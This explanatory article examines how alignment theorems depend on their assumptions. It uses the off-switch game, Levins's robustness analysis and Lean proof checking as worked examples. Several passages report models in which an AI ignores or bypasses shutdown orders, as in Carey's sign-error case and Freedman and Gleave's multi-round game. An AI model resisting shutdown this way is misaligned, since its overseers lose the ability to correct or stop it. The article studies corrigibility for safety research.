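# Tractability and Substantive Assumptions in AI Alignment Proofs

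## What tractability and substantive assumptions are

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, and some of this work uses proofs. A researcher describes an artificial agent and its surroundings in a simplified mathematical model, then derives a conclusion about the agent's behaviour, such as that it will let a human switch it off or that it will tend to avoid shutdown. Every such proof rests on assumptions. A substantive assumption represents the mechanism to which the researcher attributes the conclusion. The researcher makes a tractability assumption so that the conclusion can be derived. It does not describe that mechanism, and the researcher need not believe it. Real AI systems violate many of these assumptions, so anyone who wants to apply a theorem has to know which violations matter.

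An alignment theorem states that a conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold. If the proof is correct, no observation of a real system can refute the theorem. But people usually cite a theorem to support a target claim, which is a claim about AI systems that exist or could exist. An example is "AI systems that maximise reward will resist shutdown". The theorem behind this claim may establish only that, in one class of models and for some parameter settings, the course of action with the highest total reward never includes shutdown. To infer the target claim from the theorem, one has to show either that real systems satisfy the assumptions or that the conclusion still holds where they do not.

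### The basic concepts in one example

Suppose a software agent runs a conveyor belt in a warehouse, and an operator can ask it to stop the belt. The state is the model's description of the situation at one moment. There are three states: the belt is running with a stop request pending, the belt is running with no request pending, or the belt is at rest. While the belt is running, the agent can either carry on or stop it. Carrying on earns the agent a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged. Stopping the belt earns 3 if a request is pending and 0 if not, after which the belt stays at rest permanently and the agent earns nothing more. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "always carry on", and the optimal policy is the one with the largest total reward.

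This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent observes a state and acts, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. This dependence only on the current state and action is called the Markov property. It would fail if the operator cut the power at the third refusal, because the next state would depend on the number of earlier refusals, which none of the three states records. Full observability is the assumption that the agent sees the whole state, including whether a request is pending. Under partial observability, the agent sees only a signal of the state, such as a lamp that is right nine times in ten.

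The horizon is the number of steps over which outcomes count. It may be infinite or finite, as in an episode, which ends with a reset. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if two steps later.

Now let a request be pending and the horizon be infinite. Stopping at once is worth 3, and carrying on forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 at γ = 0.9, so carrying on is better, and 2 at γ = 0.5, so stopping is better. The two are equal at γ = 2/3. Stopping later is never better than both, because a one-step delay is worth 1 + 3γ, which exceeds 3 only when γ is above 2/3, and then delaying further is better still. This gives a small theorem that if the agent sees the state, the dynamics are Markov, the horizon is infinite and γ lies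 between 2/3 and 1, then the optimal policy never stops the belt.

If the horizon is ten steps instead of infinite, there are no later rewards to consider at the tenth step. Stopping then earns 3 and carrying on earns 1, so the optimal agent stops, and "never" is false. Now suppose the horizon stays infinite but the agent sees only the lamp. If it initially assigns a request a probability of 0.5, seeing the lamp lit raises that to 0.9, and stopping is worth 2.7 on average. The value of γ above which the agent refuses to stop falls from about 0.67 to 0.63, so every agent that refused before still refuses.

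A conclusion depends on an assumption if the conclusion fails or changes under some reasonable alternative to that assumption. The small theorem's conclusion depends on the infinite horizon, but the lamp example provides no evidence that it depends on full observability. A reader could not have learned this from the theorem's wording.

### Levins's worry

The problem is older than AI alignment. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, described it in models of animal and plant populations. He estimated that a faithful model might need a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations, and that nobody could measure all its parameters, solve it, or make sense of the solution. Biologists therefore simplify, but they can always doubt whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the details of the simplification.

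His example of a fragile result starts from the logistic equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase and K the number that the environment can carry. From this, Levins reported, one can derive that a high r leads to a smaller average population. In the equation, however, a high r does two things. It speeds up growth when the population is below K, and it also speeds up the crash when the population is above K. Nobody who defined r had the crash in mind, and it may or may not happen in nature. Another biologist had obtained the same result from a system of equations without any K, but that agreement was worth little, because a high r sped up the crash there too. And a small addition can reverse the result. With a term −px for predation from outside, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r: for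 K = 100 and p = 0.1, it is 50 at r = 0.2 and 80 at r = 0.5.

Levins's remedy was to treat one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can cope with a wide range of conditions. One model had two distinct habitats and fixed the shape of the curve relating fitness to environment. Another allowed a continuous range of environments and left the shape of the curve open. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with a simple genetic system, which supported the same conclusion.

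### Kinds of assumption, from Musgrave to Hindriks

Economists reached similar ideas while arguing about whether false assumptions matter at all. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. He even wrote that the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions. As Caamaño Alegre (2020) explains in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, Friedman thought that a fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes, and would be useless.

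Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish several types of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on the phenomenon under study, as when a physicist treats a cannonball as if it fell in a vacuum. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the logical development of the theory. Musgrave held that Friedman's dictum is false of all three types.

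He also conjectured that, under criticism, an assumption can change from a negligibility assumption to a domain assumption and then to a merely heuristic one without anyone noticing. Reviewers of alignment papers may find this familiar. The conveyor belt's infinite horizon could change in this way. Its author might first say that the belt runs for so long that the end makes no difference. When someone points to the last step, the author replies that the theorem was only ever about belts with no last step. When asked whether such belts exist, the author calls the infinite horizon a simple place to start. The formula stays the same throughout, but its support for the target claim shrinks to almost nothing.

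Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, drew finer distinctions within this scheme and accepted Musgrave's reply to Friedman except for heuristic or "early-step" assumptions, which a theorist makes in order to lift them later. Other assumptions can be reworded as claims that evidence can bear on. "There is no air" is false, but "the air makes too little difference to matter for this purpose" may well be true. Mäki's *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* uses this kind of paraphrase to rescue a sensible core from Friedman's essay. The paraphrase also makes the standard depend on the purpose, so a modeller can ignore air for a cannonball but not for a feather.

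The term "tractability assumption" comes from *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology* (Hindriks, 2006), which separates an assumption from the reason for making it. A first-order assumption is that some factor is absent or has no effect. A second-order assumption is about why the theorist makes the first-order one. A tractability assumption is the second-order assumption that the theorist does so because the first-order assumption makes a particular problem tractable. According to *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks, 2005), an assumption makes a problem tractable if the problem can be solved only with that assumption or is easier to solve with it.

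The same statement can therefore be a different kind of assumption for different people, so the formula alone does not show which kind it is. Hindriks's example is the economist Robert Hall, who assumed constant productivity growth to estimate how far firms' prices exceed their marginal costs. Hall thought that productivity shocks were unimportant for the business cycle, so he was making a negligibility assumption. An economist who believes that such shocks drive the business cycle could make the same assumption only for tractability, and might refuse to make it at all.

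### Substantive, Galilean and tractability assumptions

Philosophers who write about robustness most often use the classification in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni 2010), which sorts assumptions by their role in the model. Substantive assumptions (the paper calls them "substantial") identify the causal factors that make up the mechanism the modeller wants to make a claim about. The modeller hopes that they are realistic, meaning that the mechanism is at work in reality and is not a minor one. Galilean assumptions isolate the mechanism by leaving out a disturbing factor that the modeller expects to have some effect. Tractability assumptions are made because the mathematics requires them, and the modeller hopes that their falsehood makes no difference to the result.

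Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, sorts a standard model of predators and prey in this way:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators; r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which they attack and b their efficiency in turning food into offspring. The substantive assumption is that more prey feed more predators, which in turn leave fewer prey. The Galilean assumption is that only predators limit the prey. The tractability assumption is that each predator's catch, aV, rises in strict proportion to the number of prey. Writing the equations requires an exact curve for the catch, even though any exact curve would be false of real animals.

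### Derivational robustness and de-idealization

Levins's method of trying other simplifications tests what the philosopher James Woodward calls derivational robustness. A result has this property if it still follows when the modeller replaces one modelling assumption with another and redoes the derivation. Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that the comparison is informative only if the models share their substantive assumptions and differ in their tractability assumptions.

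Their main case is a model that Paul Krugman published in 1991 to explain why industry gathers in one region. The mechanism combines economies of scale, market power and transport costs. To make the model solvable, Krugman also gave consumers a very specific utility function and treated transport as if a fixed fraction of the goods melted on the way, like an iceberg. In 2002 Ottaviano and co-workers replaced these assumptions with a quadratic utility function and linear transport costs. Industry still gathered in one region under the same broad conditions of large economies of scale, strong market power and cheap transport. Later models also changed the production function and got the same qualitative result.

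We directly learn only about models from this, but Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that it can rightly change what one believes. If a modeller trusts the substantive assumptions more than the tractability assumptions, finding that the result does not depend on the latter gives them more reason to think that the mechanism can produce it. This modest gain does not show that the mechanism operates in any actual economy, and critics doubt that agreement among false models is evidence of much.

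De-idealization replaces a false assumption with a more realistic one, as when someone adds friction to a model of a ball rolling down a plane. A robustness test instead exchanges one false assumption for another. Fuller notes that after a successful de-idealization, the better model supports the result by itself and one can discard the old model, whereas in a robustness test no single model is better than the rest and the support comes from the whole set.

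The suitable operation depends on whether the assumption has a best replacement. Newton treated each planet as if it alone orbited the sun, because the mathematics for several planets did not yet exist. The realistic alternative was clear, so modelers should add the other planets once the mathematics is available. Krugman's utility function has no such correct alternative. If the conveyor belt's owner plans to run it for exactly 5,000 steps, then using a horizon of 5,000 is a de-idealization, and there is no point in testing several other invented horizons.

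This also affects which alternatives count as reasonable in the definition of dependence. Newton's theory predicts the planets' orbits wrongly if the gravitational constant is changed, but this is not an objection to the theory, because strong independent evidence supports one stable value. The discount factor in an alignment theorem rarely has such evidence. If a result holds at γ = 0.99 and fails at γ = 0.6, and there is no better reason to think one value describes the system than the other, the failure is a real objection.

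### Intended role and actual dependence

The label "tractability assumption" describes why an author included an assumption in a model. A reader who wants to apply the theorem needs to know whether the conclusion depends on that assumption. Fuller mainly objects that the usual classification sorts assumptions by why they were introduced, which is a poor guide to the risk they carry. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede much of this. They say that, except in a few clear cases, it is hard to know in advance which assumptions belong to the mechanism, and that a single stated assumption may both serve tractability and describe the mechanism.

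The discount factor γ in the conveyor belt example involves both kinds of assumption. We assume γ is below 1 for tractability, because at γ = 1 the reward from continuing forever is infinite and the totals can't be compared. The further assumption that γ is above 2/3 is substantive, because it concerns how much the agent values later reward and is what makes the agent refuse to stop.

Keeping the two questions apart gives four combinations.

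| | The conclusion depends on it | The conclusion does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Meant as a convenience** | A problem: the result may be an artefact of the model | Harmless, as the author hoped |
| **Meant as the mechanism** | In order, provided that real systems have the mechanism | A problem: the explanation credits the wrong thing |

Levins feared cases where a result depends on an assumption made for convenience. Hindriks describes one that misled economists about actual data. In 1957 Robert Solow proposed a way to measure productivity growth. It required firms' marginal costs, which nobody can observe, so he assumed perfect competition, under which marginal cost equals price. Measured this way, productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions. Hall later dropped the assumption and argued that this pattern was at least partly spurious, because firms were charging more than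 marginal cost and the effect of their mark-up appeared as a change in productivity. Werner Roeger found that the mark-up also explained more than 90 per cent of a gap between two versions of the measure that should have agreed.

Finding that a result depends on a tractability assumption does not always invalidate the result. Kuorikoski and colleagues observe that the dependence can be read as a defect of the model or as a hint that the assumption stands for something that matters in the world. For example, the belt agent stops in the last step of a finite run. A critic may conclude that "never stops" was an artefact of the infinite horizon, while an engineer may conclude that ends of runs influence behaviour and would be worth building in. Either way, the assumption is no longer just a convenience, and the author needs to give an argument about whether real systems satisfy it.

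The opposite mistake is to explain a result by a mechanism it does not need. Suppose someone explains the belt theorem by saying that the agent sees the operator's request and overrides it. Without the lamp, the agent has no information about requests and thinks one as likely as not. Stopping is then worth 1.5 on average and carrying on is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, so the agent carries on. It does so because it would lose reward by stopping, not because it is overriding a request, since it doesn't know whether there is one. The theorem remains true, and its conclusion holds in more cases than its author thought. But a designer who believed the explanation would work on how the agent receives requests, which would not change the agent's behavior.

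If a result depends on an assumption made only for tractability, the target claim itself is in doubt. The target claim may still hold if the model merely includes a mechanism the result doesn't need, but people may then choose the wrong remedy.

### How a convenience becomes a convention

The history of economics gives little reason to expect authors to revisit assumptions they made for convenience as the mathematics improves. Cherrier's *The Price of Virtue* traces the word "tractable" through the discipline from the 1930s. In 1932 Joan Robinson wrote that economists had to choose between manageable assumptions and realistic ones. She chose the manageable ones, with some embarrassment, and hoped for better techniques. Sixty years later Krugman called the simplifications in his own field virtues, though he also admitted that some silly assumptions "have been made so often that they come to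 seem natural."

Cherrier calls the outcome a tractability trap. An economist adopts an assumption temporarily to solve one problem. The model works, so others apply it to new problems, including some where the assumption rules out what they need to study. When macroeconomists let a single representative household stand for everybody, they could solve their models but could no longer study how a shock changes the distribution of income. By then the model is hard to replace, because any replacement must be as easy to work with. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez said that a model with an optimal capital tax of zero had lasted so long because there was no tractable alternative. Solow complained in 1986 that economists had automatically assumed for more than a century that markets clear.

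The same habit is easy to fall into with MDPs. The Markov property is part of the definition of an MDP, and a discount factor is usually included, so an author can assume both without having decided on either. A reviewer who uses the same formalism has no particular reason to question them.

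## Listing a theorem's assumptions and tracing where the proof uses them

An assumption an author makes out of habit may not appear in the theorem's statement, so a reviewer has to search the definitions and the proof for it. The search has four steps.

1. Write out every assumption, including those that sit inside definitions and payoff functions.
2. Go through the proof and note beside each line which assumptions it uses.
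3. Separate what this proof needs from what the theorem needs. Only a counterexample shows that the theorem needs an assumption.
4. Choose how to vary the assumption: delete it, exchange it for another false one, relax it by degrees, or embed the model in a more general one.

A short proof is the best place to learn this, and one of the best-known theorems in AI alignment takes only five lines.

### The off-switch game

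Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied whether an AI system would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. In their model, the AI is considering a single action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The AI moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, or wait, which means telling the human what it plans to do and letting the human allow or stop it. The AI's goal is to maximise the human's payoff:

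| AI's move | Human stops the AI | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The paper's first theorem is that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse for the AI than the other two moves, and is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the proof below, E is the average over the AI's probability distribution.

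1. If the AI waits, it gets U when the human allows the action and 0 when the human stops it.
2. The human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise.
3. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0).
4. Before it asks, the AI values waiting at E[max(U, 0)], acting at E[U] and switching off at 0.
5. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. So E[max(U, 0)] is at least max(E[U], 0).

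Suppose the AI can move a traveller to an earlier flight. This is worth +4 if the traveller wants to arrive early and −2 if not, and the AI thinks the two equally likely. Acting at once is worth (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the traveller's answer is worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2, because the traveller will stop the change in the half of cases where it does harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the general result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. Here the information is the human's answer.

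### Writing out the list

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state several assumptions in words, such as that the human is rational and that the AI works for the human's benefit. Others appear only in the payoff table. One way to find these is to look for equal entries, which often mean that the author has assumed some difference away. For example, the payoff is U whether the AI acts at once or waits and the human agrees, so the time and effort of getting the human's answer do not reduce it. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version where the AI may know things that the human does not. They point out that the same equality in their payoff function means that getting human feedback does not itself reduce the payoff.

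It also helps to look for what a definition leaves out. The table has no entry for a later move, so the game has one round. The AI also has to obey, because the table doesn't include the option of continuing after being told to stop.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Line that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer costs nothing | Payoff table | 1 |
| The AI obeys a stop order | Payoff table | 1 |
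| There is one round | No later moves in the definition | 1 |
| The human knows U | Description of the game | 2 |
| The human chooses rationally | Condition of the theorem | 2 |
| The AI and the human share one payoff | Description of the game | 3 |
| Bypassing the human costs nothing | Payoff table | 4 |
| The AI's distribution over U is correct | Formal model | None |

Tracing the proof shows that it doesn't use the paper's assumption in the last row, that the AI's probabilities for U are the ones that actually generate U. The theorem is about which move the AI rates highest, and line 5 holds for any distribution with a finite average, even an incorrect one. An AI that wrongly gave the traveller a 90 per cent chance of wanting the earlier flight would still rate waiting above acting. Correct probabilities matter for a different conclusion, that the human ends up better off.

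The rationality assumption is also weaker than it looks. The AI does the calculation in line 4, so the proof only needs the AI to expect a rational answer, whether or not the human gives one. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) makes this point and warns that if the human mistakenly approves a harmful plan, an AI that assumes the human is rational will conclude that the plan was good.

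### What the proof needs and what the theorem needs

If a line of a proof uses an assumption, that proof fails without it, but another proof of the same theorem may not need it. To show that the theorem itself needs the assumption, one must find a case where the assumption fails, all the others hold, and the conclusion is false.

This is easy for the assumption that answering is free. If answering lowers the traveller's payoff by 1.5, waiting is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while acting at once is worth 1. The other assumptions on the list still hold, so the theorem needs some limit on this loss.

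Line 2 uses the assumption that the human knows U, but only to determine whether U is positive or negative. A traveller who knows only that they want the earlier flight gives the same answer as one who knows exactly how much it is worth to them. The proof therefore still works if the human knows only the sign of U. Repairing the proof in this way shows that the weaker assumption is enough, whereas a failed search for counterexamples would only suggest it.

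Sometimes two results in one paper differ in what they need. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem covers a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. This human allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. The AI's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The theorem gives the AI's gain from waiting, compared with its next best move, as

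σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules what the AI would have done on its own. The proof relies on an identity for normal distributions.

The flight example shows that the formula fails for some other distributions. If β is 0.1, the traveller almost never errs, and the gain from waiting is almost exactly 2 − 1 = 1. The formula gives −0.5, because the slope is practically 0 at both +4 and −2, μ is 1, and the traveller overrules the AI half the time. The second theorem's formula therefore needs an assumption about the shape of the AI's belief, while the first theorem does not. A reader could easily miss this difference because the paper also illustrates the first theorem with normal distributions.

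### Four ways to vary an assumption

The easiest way to test an assumption is to delete it. This works when the model still makes sense without the assumption, as it does without the normal distribution used in the plots for the first theorem. Many assumptions cannot simply be deleted. Without the human's decision rule, for example, waiting has no defined payoff, so one has to substitute another rule.

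Relaxing by degrees suits an assumption that marks the end of a scale, such as zero cost or zero error. If the answer costs c, waiting is worth 2 − c, so it stops being the best move once c exceeds 1. If the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the AI gets 4 in a fraction (1 − ε)/2 of cases and −2 in a fraction ε/2, so waiting is worth

2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε.

This falls below 1 once the traveller errs in more than a third of cases.

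These margins are more informative than a verdict that the theorem holds or fails. Under the theorem, waiting is never worse than acting, whatever the AI believes. This is false if waiting has any positive cost c, because an AI that is certain that U is 4 values acting at 4 and waiting at 4 − c. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the corresponding result for error, that an AI which is certain of U will wait only for a rational human. Waiting can still be better in the flight example because the AI is so unsure what the traveller wants. If the AI is 90 per cent confident that the traveller wants the earlier flight, waiting is worth 3.6 and acting 3.4. The highest tolerable cost of an answer then falls from 1 to 0.2, and the highest tolerable error rate from 33 to about 5 per cent. Someone who cites the theorem for a real system therefore has to say how uncertain that system will be.

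Nobody knows the true form of human error, so it suits a test of derivational robustness, which exchanges one false assumption for another. The constant error rate ε and the function π(U) above are both invented. With π(U), waiting in the flight example stops being best at a β of about 4.8, where the traveller wrongly stops about 30 per cent of good changes and wrongly allows about 40 per cent of bad ones. In both models, waiting remains best until the traveller errs in roughly a third of cases, so the threshold does not come from the particular form of either model.

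Replacing one assumption with another can also test the mechanism. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a human who presses the switch at random, independently of U. If this human allows the action with probability p, waiting is worth pE[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. In the flight example, waiting is worth p and acting is worth 1. So the AI has a reason to wait only if the human's answer carries information about U, which is the theorem's substantive assumption.

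Embedding takes the most work. The modeller builds a larger model that contains the original as a special case, and a single derivation then covers many alternatives at once. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, did this because they thought normal beliefs and the function π(U) unrealistic. In their model, the value of waiting is

p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻.

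The action is good with probability p⁺ and bad with probability p⁻, and its average value is e⁺ when good and e⁻ when bad. The human decides correctly with probability r⁺ when the action is good and r⁻ when it is bad. Since p⁺ and p⁻ sum to 1, what the AI should do depends on only five numbers. The formula here is the one derived in the proof, which has 1 − r⁻ where the printed theorem has r⁻.

In the larger model, an overcautious supervisor weakens the AI's reason to wait more than a careless one does, a difference that could not be seen with the single error rate ε. If the traveller's only mistake is to stop good changes, waiting is worth 2 − 2ε and stops being best at an error rate of one half. If the only mistake is to allow bad changes, waiting is worth 2 − ε, which is never less than 1.

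A more general model can still introduce new assumptions. Wängberg and colleagues present their result as valid however the human's behaviour depends on U. But their proof multiplies the chance of a correct decision by the average value of a good action, which is valid only if the human is no better at judging very good actions than slightly good ones. Suppose every action is good and is worth 1 or 9 with equal chance, and the human allows every 9 and stops every 1. The formula gives waiting a value of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, but the correct value is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The flight example avoids this problem because it has only one good value and one bad one.

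### What later papers relaxed

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) relaxes the assumption that the AI has the right model of the human's payoff. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI learns what a human wants by interacting with them. The off-switch game is a simple case of CIRL.

In Carey's first game, the AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI calculates the value of the risky option as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers that option for either value of θ, whatever the human recommends. In the 5 per cent of cases where there is a sign error and θ is 1, the human loses 50. Even if the AI picks the better option in all other cases, the human's expected payoff is about −1.05.

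Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the human can get an expected value of 0.9 by recommending the safe option and ordering a shutdown if the AI disobeys. But this also fails if the AI can bypass the point where the switch works.

Carey explains that the earlier theorems do not apply because the faulty AI's beliefs about the payoff are wrong and never converge on the truth. The flight example shows how this is consistent with the last row of the assumption table. Suppose a bug makes the AI certain that the earlier flight is worth +4, which removes the uncertainty that gave it a reason to ask. The first theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that waiting is no worse than acting, and here the two are equal. If the AI also expects the traveller to make even rare mistakes, as Carey's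 AI does, it will act at once and treat any objection as one of those mistakes. The traveller then gets 1 on average instead of 2.

Freedman and Gleave examined three other assumptions one at a time, namely that the game has one round, that the human is rational and that feedback is free. For the first, they let the game run for 100 rounds, or until the AI was off, and gave the AI a choice of actions and the option of skipping a round. If the traveller rejects the earlier flight in a one-round game, the AI can do no better than to switch off. With another round to come, it can stay on, skip the current round and then propose something else, such as a better seat. If the seat has the same odds and payoffs as the flight, staying on is worth 2 and switching off is worth 0, so the AI's best policy is to ignore the order to shut down. Freedman and Gleave restored the original result by giving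 the human a third answer, which tells the AI to stay on without taking the action.

The other two assumptions caused similar problems. People find it hard to judge a plan with many steps, so errors are likely to grow with the plan's length, and an AI that expects errors has more reason to override an order. One remedy is to approve only plans where the AI asks before each small step. But the number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and if each answer carries a penalty, the best policy will skip some questions.

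Freedman and Gleave concluded that small, reasonable changes can break the result, and that people should be wary of applying it to real systems. They also noticed that when the result failed, the AI usually paused, sought more information or acted cautiously, and was unlikely to carry out the plan that the human had just rejected. Which conclusion one tests therefore matters, because "the AI switches off when told" depends on there being only one round, whereas "the AI does not do what the human has just forbidden" held up much better.

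*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that an AI will accept shutdown in a one-round off-switch game with hidden information, and bounds the probability of failure over many rounds. The proof replaces a substantive assumption by giving the AI different utilities from those in the original game, so the result is better read as a new design than as evidence that the 2016 theorem is robust.

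### Checking hypotheses with a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, one of the most widely used, the author states every hypothesis of a theorem explicitly, and a small core program called the kernel checks each inference. This partly automates tracing where a proof uses a hypothesis, because a reviewer can remove the hypothesis, check the proof again, and see which line fails.

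In *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*, Avigad, Commelin and colleagues (2024) trace where the proof of a linear algebra theorem uses its assumptions. An eigenvector of a linear map is a nonzero vector that the map only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. The theorem states that two eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. They first proved it for scalars from a field, a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero. The proof doesn't use division, so they replaced the field with a ring, where division may be impossible. Lean reported an error at the first step of the calculation, which needed multiplication to be commutative. After they added that assumption, the last step still failed because it needed the rule that if a scalar times a vector is zero, one of the two is zero. With that rule added, Lean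 accepted the original proof unchanged.

Every field has both of these properties, so the first version of the proof used the field assumption, even though the theorem holds without it. The proof of an alignment theorem can also use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't require.

Lean users also have automatic checks, called linters, for hypotheses that a proof never uses. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) describes one that flags any argument of a theorem that doesn't appear in the later arguments, the statement or the proof. The paper calls such surplus arguments a very common beginner's mistake, which is easier to make because Lean inserts some parameters automatically. According to *Designing a general library for convolutions* (2022), another tool can check whether a lemma would hold under a weaker assumption about the mathematical structure. An unused item can also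 indicate a more serious mistake. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) notes that in ordinary programming with Lean, an unused variable may mean that the programmer referred to the wrong thing or forgot part of a case analysis.

None of these tools finds an assumption that is built into a definition. A Lean version of the off-switch payoff table would have no explicit hypothesis that getting an answer loses no utility, so a linter would have nothing to flag. The remedy is to include the utility lost, c, in the definition and state c = 0 as a hypothesis. Deleting that hypothesis makes the proof of the final inequality fail, and Lean shows the step where it fails.

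Whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant also depends on its definitions. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for an AI-written formalization that passes Lean's checks but does not match the original statement. Given a theorem, its tool Lean Compass lists the project's definitions that can affect the theorem's meaning and omits anything used only in the proof. A person then has to read the listed definitions. Lean's checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass.

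Researchers have begun to check theorems about AI alignment in this way. An early example, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, proves in Lean that a protocol for debate between two AI agents before a judge works as intended. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced it as "a fairly simple theorem". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results about programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Some of these results depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be, and the Lean theorem states that dependence explicitly, as this section recommends. The paper also embeds its model in a more general one, where each program's information about the other can range from none to full access to the source code.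 In the paper's experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information led to more cooperation.

Two other papers use Lean to check only part of their arguments. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a model of human oversight of AI, has seventeen theorems checked in Lean. They cover the argument about ordered sets but not the inequalities from analysis that the paper also needs. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), on AI coding agents that improve themselves, enters its statistical claims in Lean as explicit hypotheses instead of deriving them, and labels them as such in its index. It also provides non-vacuity witnesses, which are examples where all the hypotheses hold together. Without such an example, a theorem could be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions.

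Machine-checking a proof does not strengthen the inference from the theorem to the claim it is meant to support. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and claims "profound implications" for AI and a rigorous foundation for alignment. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. But these conditions are assumptions of the theorem, and Lean cannot check whether a trained AI system satisfies them, or whether people would want the utility that such a system maximises.

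## Testing full observability

Full observability is a false assumption for almost every system that someone might apply an alignment theorem to. A coding assistant has rarely read every file that its changes affect, and the person supervising it has usually read even fewer. The first step in testing the assumption is to choose whose view to restrict, the system's or its supervisor's.

A model with one decision-maker can restrict only the agent's view, as the lamp did in the conveyor belt example. A model with an AI and a human can hide part of the state from either one, or hide different parts from each. The off-switch game already hides U, the value of the action, from the AI, and this is part of the mechanism. The assumption that the human knows everything relevant to U looks like a convenience. Testing it requires a model in which the AI knows something relevant that the human does not.

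### Replacing the state with a belief

When a single agent cannot see the state, there is a standard way to turn its problem back into an MDP. From the history h_t of its past signals and actions, the agent calculates

b_t = p(s_t | h_t),

the probability of each possible state at time t. This is the agent's belief. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes it as the sufficient statistic for a partially observable problem, which means that it keeps everything in the history that matters for predicting and acting. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the next signal. Beliefs can therefore play the part of states, and the reward for an action is its average over the states that the agent considers possible.

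Suppose γ is 0.65 in the conveyor belt example, the horizon is infinite, and the lamp gives a new reading at every step. As before, one lit reading raises the probability of a stop request from 0.5 to 0.9. A second raises it to 81/82, or about 0.988. After one lit reading, stopping is worth 2.7, less than the value of carrying on forever, which is about 2.86, so the agent carries on. After two, stopping is worth 2.96, while carrying on and looking again is worth about 2.94, so the agent stops.

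The lamp was lit both times, so no rule that maps the current reading to an action can describe this behaviour, but a rule that maps the current belief to an action can. With discounting, every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. This theorem still holds after the reduction if we replace "state" with "belief", but not if we replace it with "what the agent currently sees".

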